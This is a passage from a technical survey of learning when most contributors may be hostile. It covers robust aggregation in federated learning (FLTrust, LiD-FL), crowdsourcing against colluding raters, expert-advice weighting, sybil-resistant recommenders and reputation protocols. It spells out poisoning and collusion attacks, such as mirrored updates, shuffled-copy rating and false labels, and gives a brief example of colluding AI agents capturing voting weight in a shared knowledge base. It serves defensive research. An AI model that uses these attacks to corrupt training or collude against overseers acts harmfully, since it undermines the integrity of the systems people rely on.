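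Peng and colleagues prove that a plain average can then be the better choice if the honest data differ enough between machines. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest machine's gradient and the honest average. When the data are very uneven, false labels move a gradient by a similar distance. Leaving out constants, the error that remains after long training is

- (1 − α)²ξ² for the plain average, and
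- (1 − α)²ξ²/(2α − 1)² for the trimmed mean.

The trimmed mean's bound is about 1.6 times larger at α = 0.9 and 25 times larger at α = 0.6. Without information about which machines are hostile, no method can improve on the plain average by more than a constant factor.

If each honest machine holds examples of a different digit, every honest update looks unusual. A rule that removes extreme values then discards much of what the model needs to learn, while a plain average keeps it. A few machines with false labels shift that average only slightly.

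In Peng and colleagues' experiments, one machine in ten had false labels. For a simple digit classifier, plain averaging was clearly the worst rule for combining updates when all machines had similar data. It was the best rule when each machine held images of only one digit, although every rule then did worse under attack than plain averaging did without an attack.

Cao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less consistently. With false labels on 20% of the machines, the plain average had a lower error rate than both the median and the trimmed mean on three of six datasets. But on movement data from 30 smartphone users, the plain average had an error rate of 17%, compared with 5% for the median and the trimmed mean. A plain average is also risky unless the server's operator can be sure that attackers cannot tamper with the updates directly.

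### Scoring updates against a small clean dataset

When most machines are hostile, the server needs information from a source other than the machines. In FLTrust, a method by Cao and colleagues, the server gets it from a small clean dataset that its operator collects. Cao and colleagues suggest about 100 examples, few enough for staff to label by hand. Google created such a dataset by having its employees type on its keyboard.

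Each round of FLTrust has five steps.

1. The server trains the current model on the clean data, which gives a reference update, g₀.
2. For each machine's update gᵢ, it computes the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. The machine's trust score is this cosine, or 0 if the cosine is negative.
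4. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and applies the result to the model.

Suppose the reference is (1, 0), two honest machines send (0.8, 0.6) and three hostile machines send (−10, 0). The honest updates have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the reference, so each gets a trust score of 0.8. The hostile updates have a cosine of −1 and get a score of 0. The weighted average is (0.8, 0.6), which is what the honest machines sent. A plain average would give (−5.68, 0.24), and the coordinate-wise median would give (−10, 0).

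The attackers can do better by sending (0.8, −0.6), the mirror image of the honest update. They get the same trust score as the honest machines, and the result is (0.8, −0.12). The model still moves forward along the reference, because only updates with a positive cosine count. But the hostile majority has reversed the sideways part of the honest update, which the reference gives no information about.

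Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against existing attacks and one they designed to target it, in which the attacker knows the reference update. The table shows error rates for classifying small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset when 20 of 100 machines are hostile and the server has 100 clean examples.

| | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
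| No attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| False labels | 21% | 56% | 27% | 45% | 18% |
| Attack designed for Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Attack designed for trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

Cao and colleagues then increased the share of hostile machines. Under the attack designed for FLTrust, FLTrust's error rate stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack when about 40% of machines were hostile on three datasets and about 60% on the other three. They also report that FLTrust tolerated 90% hostile machines on the uneven digit data under every attack they tried, including this one. However, their separate test of this attack on the same data supports only a figure of over 40%.

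Updates from the untrusted machines can improve the model. On the uneven digits, a model that the server trained on its 100 clean examples alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. When Cao and colleagues let updates with negative cosines count, most attacks raised FLTrust's error rate to 90%. Without rescaling, an attack that sends very large updates raised it to 94%.

The clean data must also resemble the data the model is meant to learn. Cao and colleagues tested this by increasing the share of clean examples that came from a single class. A representative sample would contain 10% from each class.

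| Share of clean data from one class | Digits: no attack | Digits: worst attack | Photographs: no attack | Photographs: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate bias in the reference does little harm, but a severe one can ruin the model even when nobody attacks, because FLTrust then gives honest updates low scores for differing from the reference.

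Cao and colleagues prove an error bound that holds for any number of hostile machines, but it assumes that the clean data and all the honest machines' data come from the same distribution. The bound also grows in proportion to √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of clean examples. With tens of thousands of parameters and 100 clean examples, it is too loose to explain these results, so the evidence for FLTrust is mainly experimental.

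### Using clean data only where the updates disagree

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) removes the factor of √d with a method that applies semi-verified learning to the updates. False updates that shift the average a long way must also spread the updates out in some direction, so the server looks for directions in which the updates vary too much.

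As long as at least p directions have a variance above a set threshold, the server keeps removing updates at random, with a higher chance of removing those that lie further out in the p most variable directions. Once it stops, it uses the clean data to estimate the average gradient in those p directions. In all other directions, it uses the average of the remaining updates.

The clean data therefore have to determine only p numbers instead of d, and p can be about 1/α however large the model is. Suppose there are 10,000 parameters, 50 clean examples and an honest share of 0.2, and that the gradients from single examples have a standard deviation of σ in every direction. Averaging the clean examples alone would give an error of about 14σ. Using them for only five directions contributes an error of about 0.3σ, ignoring constants. If each machine holds s examples and the attacker corrupts machines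 at random, the total error is proportional to

(σ/√α)(1/√N + 1/√s).

If the attacker chooses which machines to corrupt after seeing their updates, √s becomes √(αs). Liu, Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee requires that the honest machines' data and the clean data all come from the same distribution. It also requires the number of machines to be at least on the order of d/α, which is about five million machines for a million parameters and α = 0.2. It allows the attacker to know the algorithm and every honest update, but not the clean data.

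In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao and Wan (2023) explain why this secrecy is necessary. Suppose the clean examples average 5 on some parameter and the honest updates are around 7. An attacker who knows the clean average can replace half of the updates with their mirror images on the other side of it, around 3. Both clusters are then equally far from 5, so the untrusted updates don't help the server choose between them. In FLTrust's adaptive test, the attacker had this kind of knowledge, so the test was harder in that respect than the setting Liu, Huang and colleagues consider.

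Liu, Huang and colleagues tested their method with 500 machines, 400 of them hostile, and 50 clean examples. On simulated data with 20 parameters, it performed about as well as two earlier methods that also use clean data. It did better than both with 50 parameters, and by a wider margin with 100. It also generally did best at training a small neural network to recognize digits, though its advantage there was slight when only 100 machines were hostile.

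These tests do not follow the theory closely. The proof requires p to be more than 8/α, which means more than 40 in the case with 400 hostile machines, but the simulations used 5. The digit network has about 25,000 parameters, and the theory would require more than 100,000 machines for a network that size. The hostile machines sent only random noise or reversed gradients, and the comparison left out FLTrust. The experiments are good evidence that the method can handle crude attacks by a large majority, but they don't show how well it would handle an attack designed to defeat it.

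### Keeping a list of models

The server may have no clean data, perhaps because privacy rules prevent its operator from collecting any. For this case, *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies list-decodable learning to whole models. The server keeps a list of q models, and the method guarantees only that at least one is good.

In each round, the server picks one model from the list and one machine, both at random. The machine trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server adds the resulting model to the list. Every machine then votes for one of the q + 1 models. Honest machines vote for the one with the lowest error on their own data, while hostile machines can vote for any model. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

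The list must contain at least 1/α models, rounded down. With α = 0.4, the minimum is two, so each vote is between three models. The model with the fewest votes gets at most a third of the votes. If all the honest machines vote for the same model, it gets at least 40% and stays on the list, whatever the hostile machines do.

The server has to know a lower bound on α to choose the list's length. The proof also assumes that all machines have data from the same distribution, so that the same model is best for every honest machine. It covers only simple models whose error has a single minimum. Training can also be slow, because a round is sure to make progress only if the server picks both the best model and an honest machine. This has probability α/q, which is 20% for α = 0.4 and q = 2, and 4% for α = 0.2 and q = 5.

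Liu, Shan and colleagues tested the method on 35 machines, 60% of them hostile, with a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes. When the models were neural networks, the best model on the list classified 71% to 73% of the characters correctly under six attacks. A plain average, the coordinate-wise median and two other robust rules never exceeded 33% under five of those attacks. Under the sixth, which used random noise, a rule that limits the length of each update reached 78%.

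Those figures are for the best model on the list. The server cannot identify that model by itself, but each honest machine can by testing the models on its own data. The method therefore suits a phone keyboard, where every phone can choose its own model. A company that has to release one model to everybody would still need trusted data to choose it.

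## Selecting good items when most raters may collude

A website that publishes a single list of its best restaurants has to decide which raters to believe. The same problem arises in large online courses, where students grade each other's work and may agree to inflate their grades. Steinhardt and colleagues study this problem with n raters, m items and a manager who can rate a few items personally. At least αn raters are honest, and the others may collude in any way.

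Each item has a true quality between 0 and 1, defined as the score the manager would give it on average. Each rater scores about k random items, and the manager scores about k₀. The goal is to select the top fraction β of the items, such as the best tenth. The method succeeds if the average quality of its selection is at most ε below that of the true top items.

### Why the manager has to rate some items

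Suppose 40 of 100 raters are honest. Another 40 use the shuffled-copy attack mentioned earlier, attaching the honest raters' scores to different restaurants. The average scores for six restaurants might look like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 honest raters | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 40 colluders | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The best restaurants could be A and B or E and F, and the raters' scores cannot settle which.

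The manager's own ratings can help identify the honest group. If the manager tries restaurant A and rates it about 0.9, the first group is probably the honest one. Trying C would help much less, because the groups' ratings of C differ by only 0.1 and the manager's ratings contain some error. Meister and Valiant give an extreme example of how much one trusted answer can reveal. If the reports establish that all items have the same value, either all are good or all are bad, and checking one shows which.

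The manager rates items only after the raters have finished. If the manager rated first, colluders who knew which items had been checked could rate those honestly and lie about the others. Rating afterwards also suits open-ended tasks with no answer key, such as "draw an interesting picture", because the manager can still judge a few of the results.

### From a mostly empty table to a selection

The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and in a large table two raters will probably have rated no items in common, so the learner cannot find the honest group by comparing pairs of raters. Steinhardt and colleagues instead use the fact that the honest raters' rows would be very similar if complete. Their algorithm has five steps.

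1. Assign random items to the raters, collect their scores and enter a zero in every empty cell.
2. Fill in a second table that estimates each rater's favourite items. Its cells contain weights between 0 and 1, and the weights in each row add up to at most βm. The learner puts as much weight as possible on items with high scores, subject to a limit on how varied the rows can be.
3. Compare each row with the manager's ratings, by multiplying each rating by the row's weight for that item and adding up the results.
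4. Average the αn rows with the highest totals, which gives one weight per item.
5. Select at most βm items at random, so that each item's chance of selection equals its weight. Check the selection against a second set of the manager's ratings, and draw again if it does much worse than the weights predicted.

The limit in step 2 is a low-rank constraint. A table's rank is the smallest number of rows needed to build all its rows by scaling and adding, so a table of identical rows has rank 1. Because rank is hard to optimize directly, the algorithm limits the *nuclear norm*, a related quantity that standard methods can handle.

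The honest raters' ideal rows have a nuclear norm of √(αβnm). The limit must be at least 1/α times as large, because colluders can add shuffled copies of the honest pattern until there are 1/α groups of equal size. Steinhardt and colleagues multiply this minimum by 2/ε to stop colluders from using up the limit and distorting the honest rows. At α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 100 times the norm of the honest rows.

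The cap on each row's total weight gives every rater the same number of favourites, which prevents another attack. Without the cap, if only a tenth of the restaurants were good, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of them would have more influence than an honest rater who praised a tenth.

Some of the rows the learner averages in step 4 may belong to colluders. This does little harm, because a row gets a high total only if it favours items the manager also rates highly.

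### What the honest raters must be like

The proof requires honest raters to make independent errors. It also requires them to agree roughly with the manager about which items are better. Let r_j be the manager's average score for item j, and A_ij the average score that honest rater i would give it. Whenever the manager prefers item j to item l, the scores must satisfy

r_j − r_l ≤ L · (A_ij − A_il) + ε₀.

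A harsh rater who gives every item half the manager's score satisfies this with L = 2 and ε₀ = 0. If items are either good or bad and a rater matches the manager's verdict three times out of five, L = 5.

The selection's average quality is then at most (L + 1)ε + ε₀ below the best possible. Going from L = 1 to L = 5 triples the first term. To restore the original guarantee, ε must be three times smaller, which multiplies each rater's work by 81. More ratings cannot reduce ε₀. For example, if every honest rater overrates restaurants with good views and the manager cares only about the food, the selection can also favor restaurants with good views.

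### How many ratings the method needs

When there are at least as many items as raters, the required numbers of ratings are, up to constants,

- k₀ = log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) for the manager, and
- k = (m/n) / (βα³ε⁴) for each rater.

If α = 0.2, the goal is to find the top tenth of the items (β = 0.1) with an error of ε = 0.1, and there are as many items as raters, then the manager needs log(500)/0.001, or about 6,200 ratings. Each rater needs 1/(0.1 × 0.008 × 0.0001), or 12.5 million.

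| Honest share α | Error ε | Manager's ratings | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 5,500 | 1.6 million |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 6,200 | 12.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6,900 | 100 million |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1,400 | 780,000 |

Neither number grows with the size of the system, as long as there are as many items as raters. With a billion of each, the manager would still have to make only about 6,200 ratings. That number also depends little on how many raters are honest. Cutting the honest share from 0.2 to 0.01 raises it only to about 9,200. It is close to the minimum too, since Steinhardt and colleagues show that when α is at most β, no method can succeed with fewer than about 1/(βε²) ratings from the manager, which is 1,000 for the top tenth and an error of 0.1.

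The raters' workload is impractical. At these settings, each rater would have to rate about 12.5 million items, so the guarantee doesn't cover smaller collections. At ten seconds per rating, this would take each rater about 17 years of full-time work, while the manager would finish in about 17 hours. With ten times as many items as raters, each rater would have ten times as much to do.

Much of this requirement comes from the loose limit on the nuclear norm. With equal numbers of items and raters, the limit is (2/(αε)) · n√(αβ), and random errors can skew the optimization by at most about √k times that. For the proof to work, this error must be less than εαβkn, a fraction ε of the number of ratings that honest raters give to the top items. Solving for k gives the 1/(βα³ε⁴) above. Without the extra factor of 2/ε in the limit, k would be 1/(βα³ε²), or 125,000 ratings per rater. Steinhardt and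 colleagues don't know whether the factor is necessary. They suggest that the true requirement could be as low as log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), or about 1,600, but they haven't proved it.

### Training a classifier with a few expert answers

Trusted answers help much more if honest contributors almost never make mistakes. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) studies how to train a classifier, which is a rule for labelling new items, such as a spam filter. A share α of the people who label the training examples always label correctly, and the others may give any labels. An expert can also answer a few questions, which the paper calls *golden queries*.

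Suppose 20 of 100 labelers are perfect. If 85 of them call a message spam, it is spam, because at most 80 can be wrong. If 75 call it spam and 25 disagree, the majority could be wrong, so the learner asks the expert and drops every labeler who gave the wrong answer. The 20 perfect labelers always remain, so their share of the pool rises from 20% to 80% if the 75 were wrong, or to about 27% if the 25 were wrong. Colluders can stay in the pool only by answering correctly whenever the learner checks.

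The learner estimates the size of each majority from a random sample of labelers. It repeats this until perfect labelers are a large majority, after which voting is reliable. Awasthi and colleagues put the number of expert answers needed at no more than 2/α, or ten when α = 0.2. When α is close to one half, such as 0.4, the learner needs only one. These numbers do not depend on how many examples the learner uses or how accurate the classifier must be.

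The method also limits the number of ordinary labels. Simple voting needs more votes per example as the dataset grows, because more examples create more chances for a wrong majority. Awasthi and colleagues instead train three moderately accurate classifiers on small, carefully labelled sets. The second concentrates on examples that the first gets wrong, and the third on examples where the first two disagree. If each has an error rate of at most p on the kind of examples it was trained on, their majority vote has an error rate of at most 3p² − 2p³. When p is 10%, this bound is 2.8%.

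Real labelers are rarely perfect, and a majority can be wrong without any collusion. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) mentions a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly endorsed Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. The paper's method allows each honest labeler to err with probability up to η on any example, provided η is less than α/16. At α = 0.2, the error rate must be below 1.25%.

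The limit on η exists because each expert answer now also removes the honest labelers who happened to get that question wrong. The honest share still rises if the adversaries lose a larger fraction of their number. Zeng and Shen show that the number of expert answers is proportional to

T = log((α − αη)/(α − η)) / log(1/(1 − η)).

At α = 0.2, T is 4.0 if honest labelers never err and 4.1 if they err 1% of the time. With the algorithm's constants and a 1% error rate, the learner needs at most 40 expert answers before the honest share reaches 70% and it switches to voting.

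| Method | What honest contributors may get wrong | Trusted answers at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues (top tenth, error 0.1) | Frequent independent errors | About 6,200, times a constant |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Nothing | At most 10 |
| Zeng and Shen | 1% of labels | At most 40 |

These figures are for different tasks, but most of the gap arises because one wrong answer is good evidence against a labeler who should almost never be wrong, whereas a manager working with error-prone raters has to estimate averages. The expert also answers questions on which labelers disagree, while the manager rates random items. Steinhardt and colleagues leave open whether choosing questions based on earlier ratings would reduce the work in their setting.

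### Can patterns of agreement replace trusted answers?

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) describe a method that might seem to work without any trusted answers even when most annotators are adversaries. They say it can in principle tolerate up to M − K² adversaries among M annotators, where K is the number of possible labels. With 100 annotators and two labels, that is about 95.

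The method relies on a model of annotator error that Dawid and Skene introduced in the late 1970s. Each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each label to items of each true class. One annotator might recognize 90% of spam but also mark 20% of legitimate messages as spam. The key assumption is that annotators' errors are independent of each other once the item's true label is fixed (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*).

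A learner that knows the confusion matrices can do better than majority voting, which treats all annotators as equally reliable. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and each annotator is equally accurate on both. The best weight for a vote is then log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. This weight is 2.20 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one vote from the first outweighs five from annotators like the second.

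The learner can estimate these accuracies from how often annotators agree. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses a simpler version of the model, in which one number describes each annotator's accuracy. With two labels, an annotator with accuracy p has skill s = 2p − 1, and two annotators agree with probability (1 + s₁s₂)/2. If three annotators have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, their pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, and the learner can calculate the skills from these rates.

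But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% produce the same agreement rates, because reversing the sign of every skill leaves the products unchanged. The learner can choose between the two solutions only by assuming that honest annotators do better than chance.

Traganitis and Giannakis apply the general model to a table of agreement rates between all pairs of annotators. With K possible labels, K² numbers describe each honest annotator's behaviour, so the honest annotators' columns lie in a subspace of at most K² dimensions. The method groups annotators whose columns lie in the same subspace. It requires more than K² honest annotators, which means more than 4 for two labels and more than 100 for ten.

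This step assumes that adversaries cannot see the honest annotators' answers, though they may collude and use all the items. If they could see those answers, their own might depend on the honest annotators' individual mistakes, and the honest columns would no longer have to fit the pattern. Steinhardt and colleagues' method does not need this restriction.

Even with the restriction, the learner has to decide which group is honest. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators agree on a set of false labels unrelated to the true ones, and each reports those labels with independent mistakes. This is the shuffled-copy attack again. Assuming that honest annotators beat chance does not help, because the colluders also beat chance when scored against their false labels. The learner may be able to separate the groups, but it cannot tell from the labels which to trust.

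Traganitis and Giannakis therefore assume either that most annotators are honest, which brings back the limit of one half, or that one particular annotator is honest, which identifies that annotator's group as the honest one. Tolerating more than half requires the second assumption. The method needs no trusted answers from an expert, but knowing that a particular annotator is honest still gives the learner a set of reports it can trust.

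Methods with neither source of trust need most raters to be reliable. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows almost half of the workers to depart from the simpler error model, and Ma and Olshevsky also assume that most workers follow it. Awasthi and colleagues can identify good but imperfect labelers without asking an expert, but only if those labelers are in the majority.

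In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study experts who give yes-or-no reports on a single question. They prove that, if few enough experts are adversarial, the trimmed mean is the best rule for minimizing the average absolute error. Their bound on the extra error that adversaries cause grows in proportion to (1 − α)/(2α − 1), where α is the fraction of experts who are honest. As α falls toward one half, this factor rises from 0.125 at α = 0.9 to 2 at α = 0.6 and 24.5 at α = 0.51.

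Traganitis and Giannakis have only experimental evidence that one trusted annotator is enough, and they leave a theoretical analysis to future work. They added simulated adversaries to six real crowdsourcing datasets. When the adversaries gave the same wrong answer on 90% of the items and the correct answer on the rest, the version with a trusted annotator was the most accurate of the methods they compared. The version that assumes an honest majority did about as well until half the annotators were adversarial.

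More careful adversaries were harder to find. One simulation had 60 annotators, 30% of them adversarial. The adversaries imitated honest annotators on most items, even making independent mistakes as they do, and agreed on false answers for the rest. When they falsified only a small share of the items, the method put all 60 annotators in one group and detected no adversaries.

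## Reputation earned from checked outcomes

The manager of a restaurant website had to rate some restaurants personally to find out which raters to trust. A diner who chooses restaurants from reviews gets similar information without this extra work, because each meal shows whether that restaurant's reviews were right. Similarly, a learner who acts on a weather forecast, stock tip or film recommendation observes the outcome soon afterwards.

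The proof of the majority barrier fails when the learner can check outcomes. If four reviewers give a restaurant 7 and four give it 3, the learner can't tell from the reports which group is honest, but eating there gives it evidence. It has to choose its first meal without that evidence, so it will make some bad choices. The number depends on how it uses each outcome to adjust its trust in the reviewers.

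### Following one good expert among many

Theorists call the simplest version of this problem *prediction with expert advice*. In each of T rounds, n experts each recommend an action and the learner follows one of them. The learner then finds out how well every recommendation would have worked. An expert can be a person, a program or a fixed rule, and all but one of them may be colluding against the learner. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert.

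The standard method gives each expert a weight of 1 and follows an expert with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, it updates every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ · e^(−η·ℓᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is expert i's loss in that round, between 0 and 1, and η controls how severely the learner punishes errors. With η = 0.69, a completely wrong recommendation halves an expert's weight.

Suppose one of ten experts is always right and the other nine always agree on a wrong answer. A majority vote would be wrong every time, but with η = 0.69, the correct expert's share of the weight grows quickly.

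| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of following the good expert | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% | 93% | 98% |

The learner makes 3.8 mistakes on average, however many rounds follow. Colluders can do more harm by mixing good advice with bad. A colluder who is right for a hundred rounds has as much weight as the good expert and can then mislead the learner, but each lie halves that weight.

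The general bound comes from comparing two weights. Let L be the learner's expected total loss and L* the best expert's total loss. The total weight starts at n and shrinks whenever the learner is likely to suffer a loss, so after T rounds it is at most n·e^(−ηL + η²T). The best expert's weight is e^(−ηL*), which cannot exceed the total. Therefore

L − L* ≤ (log n)/η + ηT.

If η is too small, the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, and if it is too large, the learner overreacts to a good expert's occasional errors. The best choice is η = √(log n / T), which gives a regret of at most 2√(T log n). *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) derives this standard result in a more general form.

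Over 10,000 rounds, √(T log n) is about 215 for 100 experts and 372 for a million. Even if the other 999,999 experts are all hostile, the regret is only about 70% higher than with 99 hostile experts.

The outcome has to be independent of the experts' own votes. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. Part of an agent's voting weight is a score that rises when the agent's vote matches the final decision and falls when it doesn't. Suppose this score alone determines voting weight, every agent starts at 0.5, and 60 of 100 agents collude. After the colluders have won ten votes, their scores are 0.92 and the honest agents' scores are 0.08, so the colluders' share of the voting weight has grown from 60% to 94%. The full system adds a second score, which can start from a set of agents that an administrator endorses.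 This gives the system a source of trust other than agreement with past decisions.

### Capping the damage from a million fake raters

If all experts start with equal weight, an attacker who creates a million fake experts controls nearly all of the learner's first decisions. A website can avoid this by giving new raters almost no influence until their ratings have proved useful.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method of this kind, the *Influence Limiter*, which makes no assumption about what share of the raters is honest. The paper mentions Digg, a site that recommended articles based on readers' votes, where a side market let people pay for high ratings.

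The site predicts whether one particular user, the target, will like an item. Ratings arrive one at a time, and each can move the prediction. Suppose the site first predicts a 50% chance that the target will like a film. One rater moves this to 60%, and the next moves it to 30%. The target then watches the film and likes it. If the site measures error as the distance from 100%, the first rater reduced the error by 0.1 and the second increased it by 0.3. The site adds 0.1 to the first rater's reputation and subtracts 0.3 from the second's.

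Each rater has an allowance, which starts at c/n and then rises and falls with these credits and charges. Before applying a rating, the site scales it down so that it can't do more damage than the rater's allowance. No rater can therefore do more than c/n of net damage, and an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c. The site's operator chooses c and n.

An attacker might try to earn credit by having one fake account spoil a prediction and another repair it. The second account's allowance then grows only by as much as the first account lost, so the total damage is still at most c.

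This protection makes the site ignore useful ratings from genuine newcomers. Take n = 1,000,000 and c = 1, where a completely wrong prediction has an error of 1. Every rater starts with an allowance of one millionth. Suppose each of a genuine rater's ratings would reduce the error by 0.1 if the site applied it in full. With an allowance of R, the site applies only a fraction R of each rating, so each one reduces the error by about 0.1R and the allowance grows by that amount, or 10% per item. The allowance takes 145 items to reach 1. Over those items, the rater could have reduced the error by 14.5 but actually reduced it by about 1, so the site has lost about 13.5.

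A less informative rater, whose ratings would each reduce the error by 0.01, needs about 1,400 items to reach full influence, but the total loss is still about 13. Both losses are close to the natural logarithm of 1,000,000, which is 13.8. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each genuine rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), so protecting against a trillion fake accounts instead of a million would only double that limit.

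They also prove a matching lower bound. Any system that limits the damage from n fake raters to c must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information proportional to log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Among a million random guessers, on average about one will get 20 yes-or-no items right in a row. The site therefore cannot safely give much influence to a new rater with the same record, even if that rater is genuine.

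An attacker who can create unlimited accounts can meet any track record the site requires, because with enough accounts guessing, some will reach it by luck. Resnick and Sami conclude that a system robust against unlimited fake accounts, or sybils, must discard all information from genuine raters.

The damage limit also applies separately to each target, or to each group of users who receive the same recommendations, and it counts only the immediate effect of a rating on the prediction. An attacker who knows the site's algorithm could submit a rating that does little harm by itself but causes the algorithm to misinterpret later ones. Resnick and Sami leave this attack as an open problem.

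### When the outcomes are reports too

A target who rates ten films a year would need more than 14 years to rate 145. Users could learn much faster by pooling their experiences, but then most of the outcomes would be other users' reports, and some users will lie.

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) shows how users can pool outcomes even when most of them are dishonest. There are N users and M experts. In each round, one user follows an expert, observes how well every expert would have done, and posts the results for the other users. A dishonest user can post false results that make good experts look bad.

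The algorithm gives each expert an overall weight, as before, and also learns a weight for each pair of expert and user, which determines whether that expert should advise that user. If a user keeps reporting that an expert does worse than the advice the user would otherwise get, the expert stops advising that user. The user's reports then no longer reduce the expert's overall weight, so the expert keeps its influence with everyone else.

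For any group of honest users, the total regret over T rounds is at most proportional to √(T(log M + N)). When α is below one half, the average honest user's regret over k decisions is proportional to

√(k(log(M)/h + log(1/α))),

where h is the number of honest users. A user who learns alone has a regret of about √(k log M). With a million experts, that is √(13.8k). In a large community where 10% of users are honest, pooling reduces it to about √(2.3k), or 40% as much. The 2.3 is log(10), which is the cost of finding out which of ten equally large groups of users to learn from.

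The method requires each user to see how every expert would have done. But users often see only the result of their own choice. A diner who visits one restaurant, for example, learns nothing about the others. In the 2017 dissertation, Christiano proves that in this setting, if any number of users may lie, pooling experiences helps very little in the worst case. Each honest user may have to try a large share of the options alone. The limit is much less severe if users only have to accept or reject one proposed option at a time.

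### A trust matrix for exchanging favours

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies such accept-or-reject decisions using a game about favours. Each round randomly pairs two of the N users, say Alice and Bob. Alice can give up 1 unit of value to do Bob a favour worth 1 + ε to him on average. The actual benefit is either 0 or a larger amount, ρ. If Bob reports that he got nothing, Alice may have cheated, Bob may be lying, or the favour may have failed by chance. Other users usually cannot tell which.

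If the honest users could identify each other, they could do favours only for each other. After k rounds per user, each would have gained αεk on average. The protocol is designed to come close to this gain without knowing who is honest.

It uses a *trust matrix*, which has an entry P_ab for every pair of users a and b. This is the probability that the protocol will let them interact. All entries start at 1, so everybody is trusted at first. After each round, the users report their payoffs, and a learning algorithm chooses how much to lower each entry (a "cut", C_ab) or raise it (a "join", J_ab). The new entry is

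P_ab − C_ab·P_ab + J_ab·(1 − P_ab).

If P_ab is 0.8, a cut of 0.25 lowers it to 0.6 and a join of 0.25 raises it to 0.85.

Most pairs of users rarely meet, so the algorithm cannot evaluate each pair from its history alone. It evaluates changes that affect whole groups, such as having a group's members interact more with each other and less with outsiders. There are too many possible groups to check one by one, but an approximation lets the algorithm run in polynomial time.

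The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once. If the members of H were earning much less than they would by dealing only with each other, joining them together and cutting them off from outsiders would have improved the payoffs substantially. But the learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed change of this kind, and the matrix changes slowly, so no large improvement can have remained available. The protocol doesn't need to identify the honest group. Several groups with incompatible tastes can use it together, and each will do nearly as well as it would on its own.

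When Alice does Bob a favour, she loses something and only he benefits, but the learning algorithm needs a single payoff for each interaction. Christiano therefore adds a digital currency, which moves from the user who benefited to the one who helped. The transfers depend on the users' balances, so that no balance ever reaches zero. With simpler currencies, attackers could hoard money until honest users had too little left to trade with each other. The proof for this version assumes that any two honest users expect to gain equally from their interactions, for example because each has equally many chances to help the other.

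After T rounds in total, the honest group's payoff falls short of what its members would have earned by dealing only with each other by at most about

ρN^(1/3)T^(2/3).

No protocol can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ρ√(NT). Christiano proves this by considering payoffs that are coin flips, so every protocol earns zero on average. By chance, some group of users would still have earned about ρ√(NT) by dealing only with each other. A guarantee that covers every possible group must allow for this shortfall, because no protocol can distinguish luck from honesty in advance.

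### How long honest users must wait to gain

With k rounds per user, T = kN, so the upper bound on the total shortfall is ρNk^(2/3). Dividing it among the αN honest users gives each an average payoff of at least

αεk − ρk^(2/3)/α,

ignoring constants. This becomes positive when k exceeds (ρ/(α²ε))³. Suppose a favour costs 1 and gives the recipient either 0 or 4 with equal chance, so that ε = 1 and ρ = 4. If half the users are honest, the average honest user is sure to gain after 16³ = 4,096 rounds per user. If a tenth are honest, it takes 400³, or 64 million.

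| Honest share α | Rounds per user with Christiano's bound | If the shortfall could be as low as ρ√(NT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 0.25 | 262,144 | 4,096 |
| 0.1 | 64 million | 160,000 |

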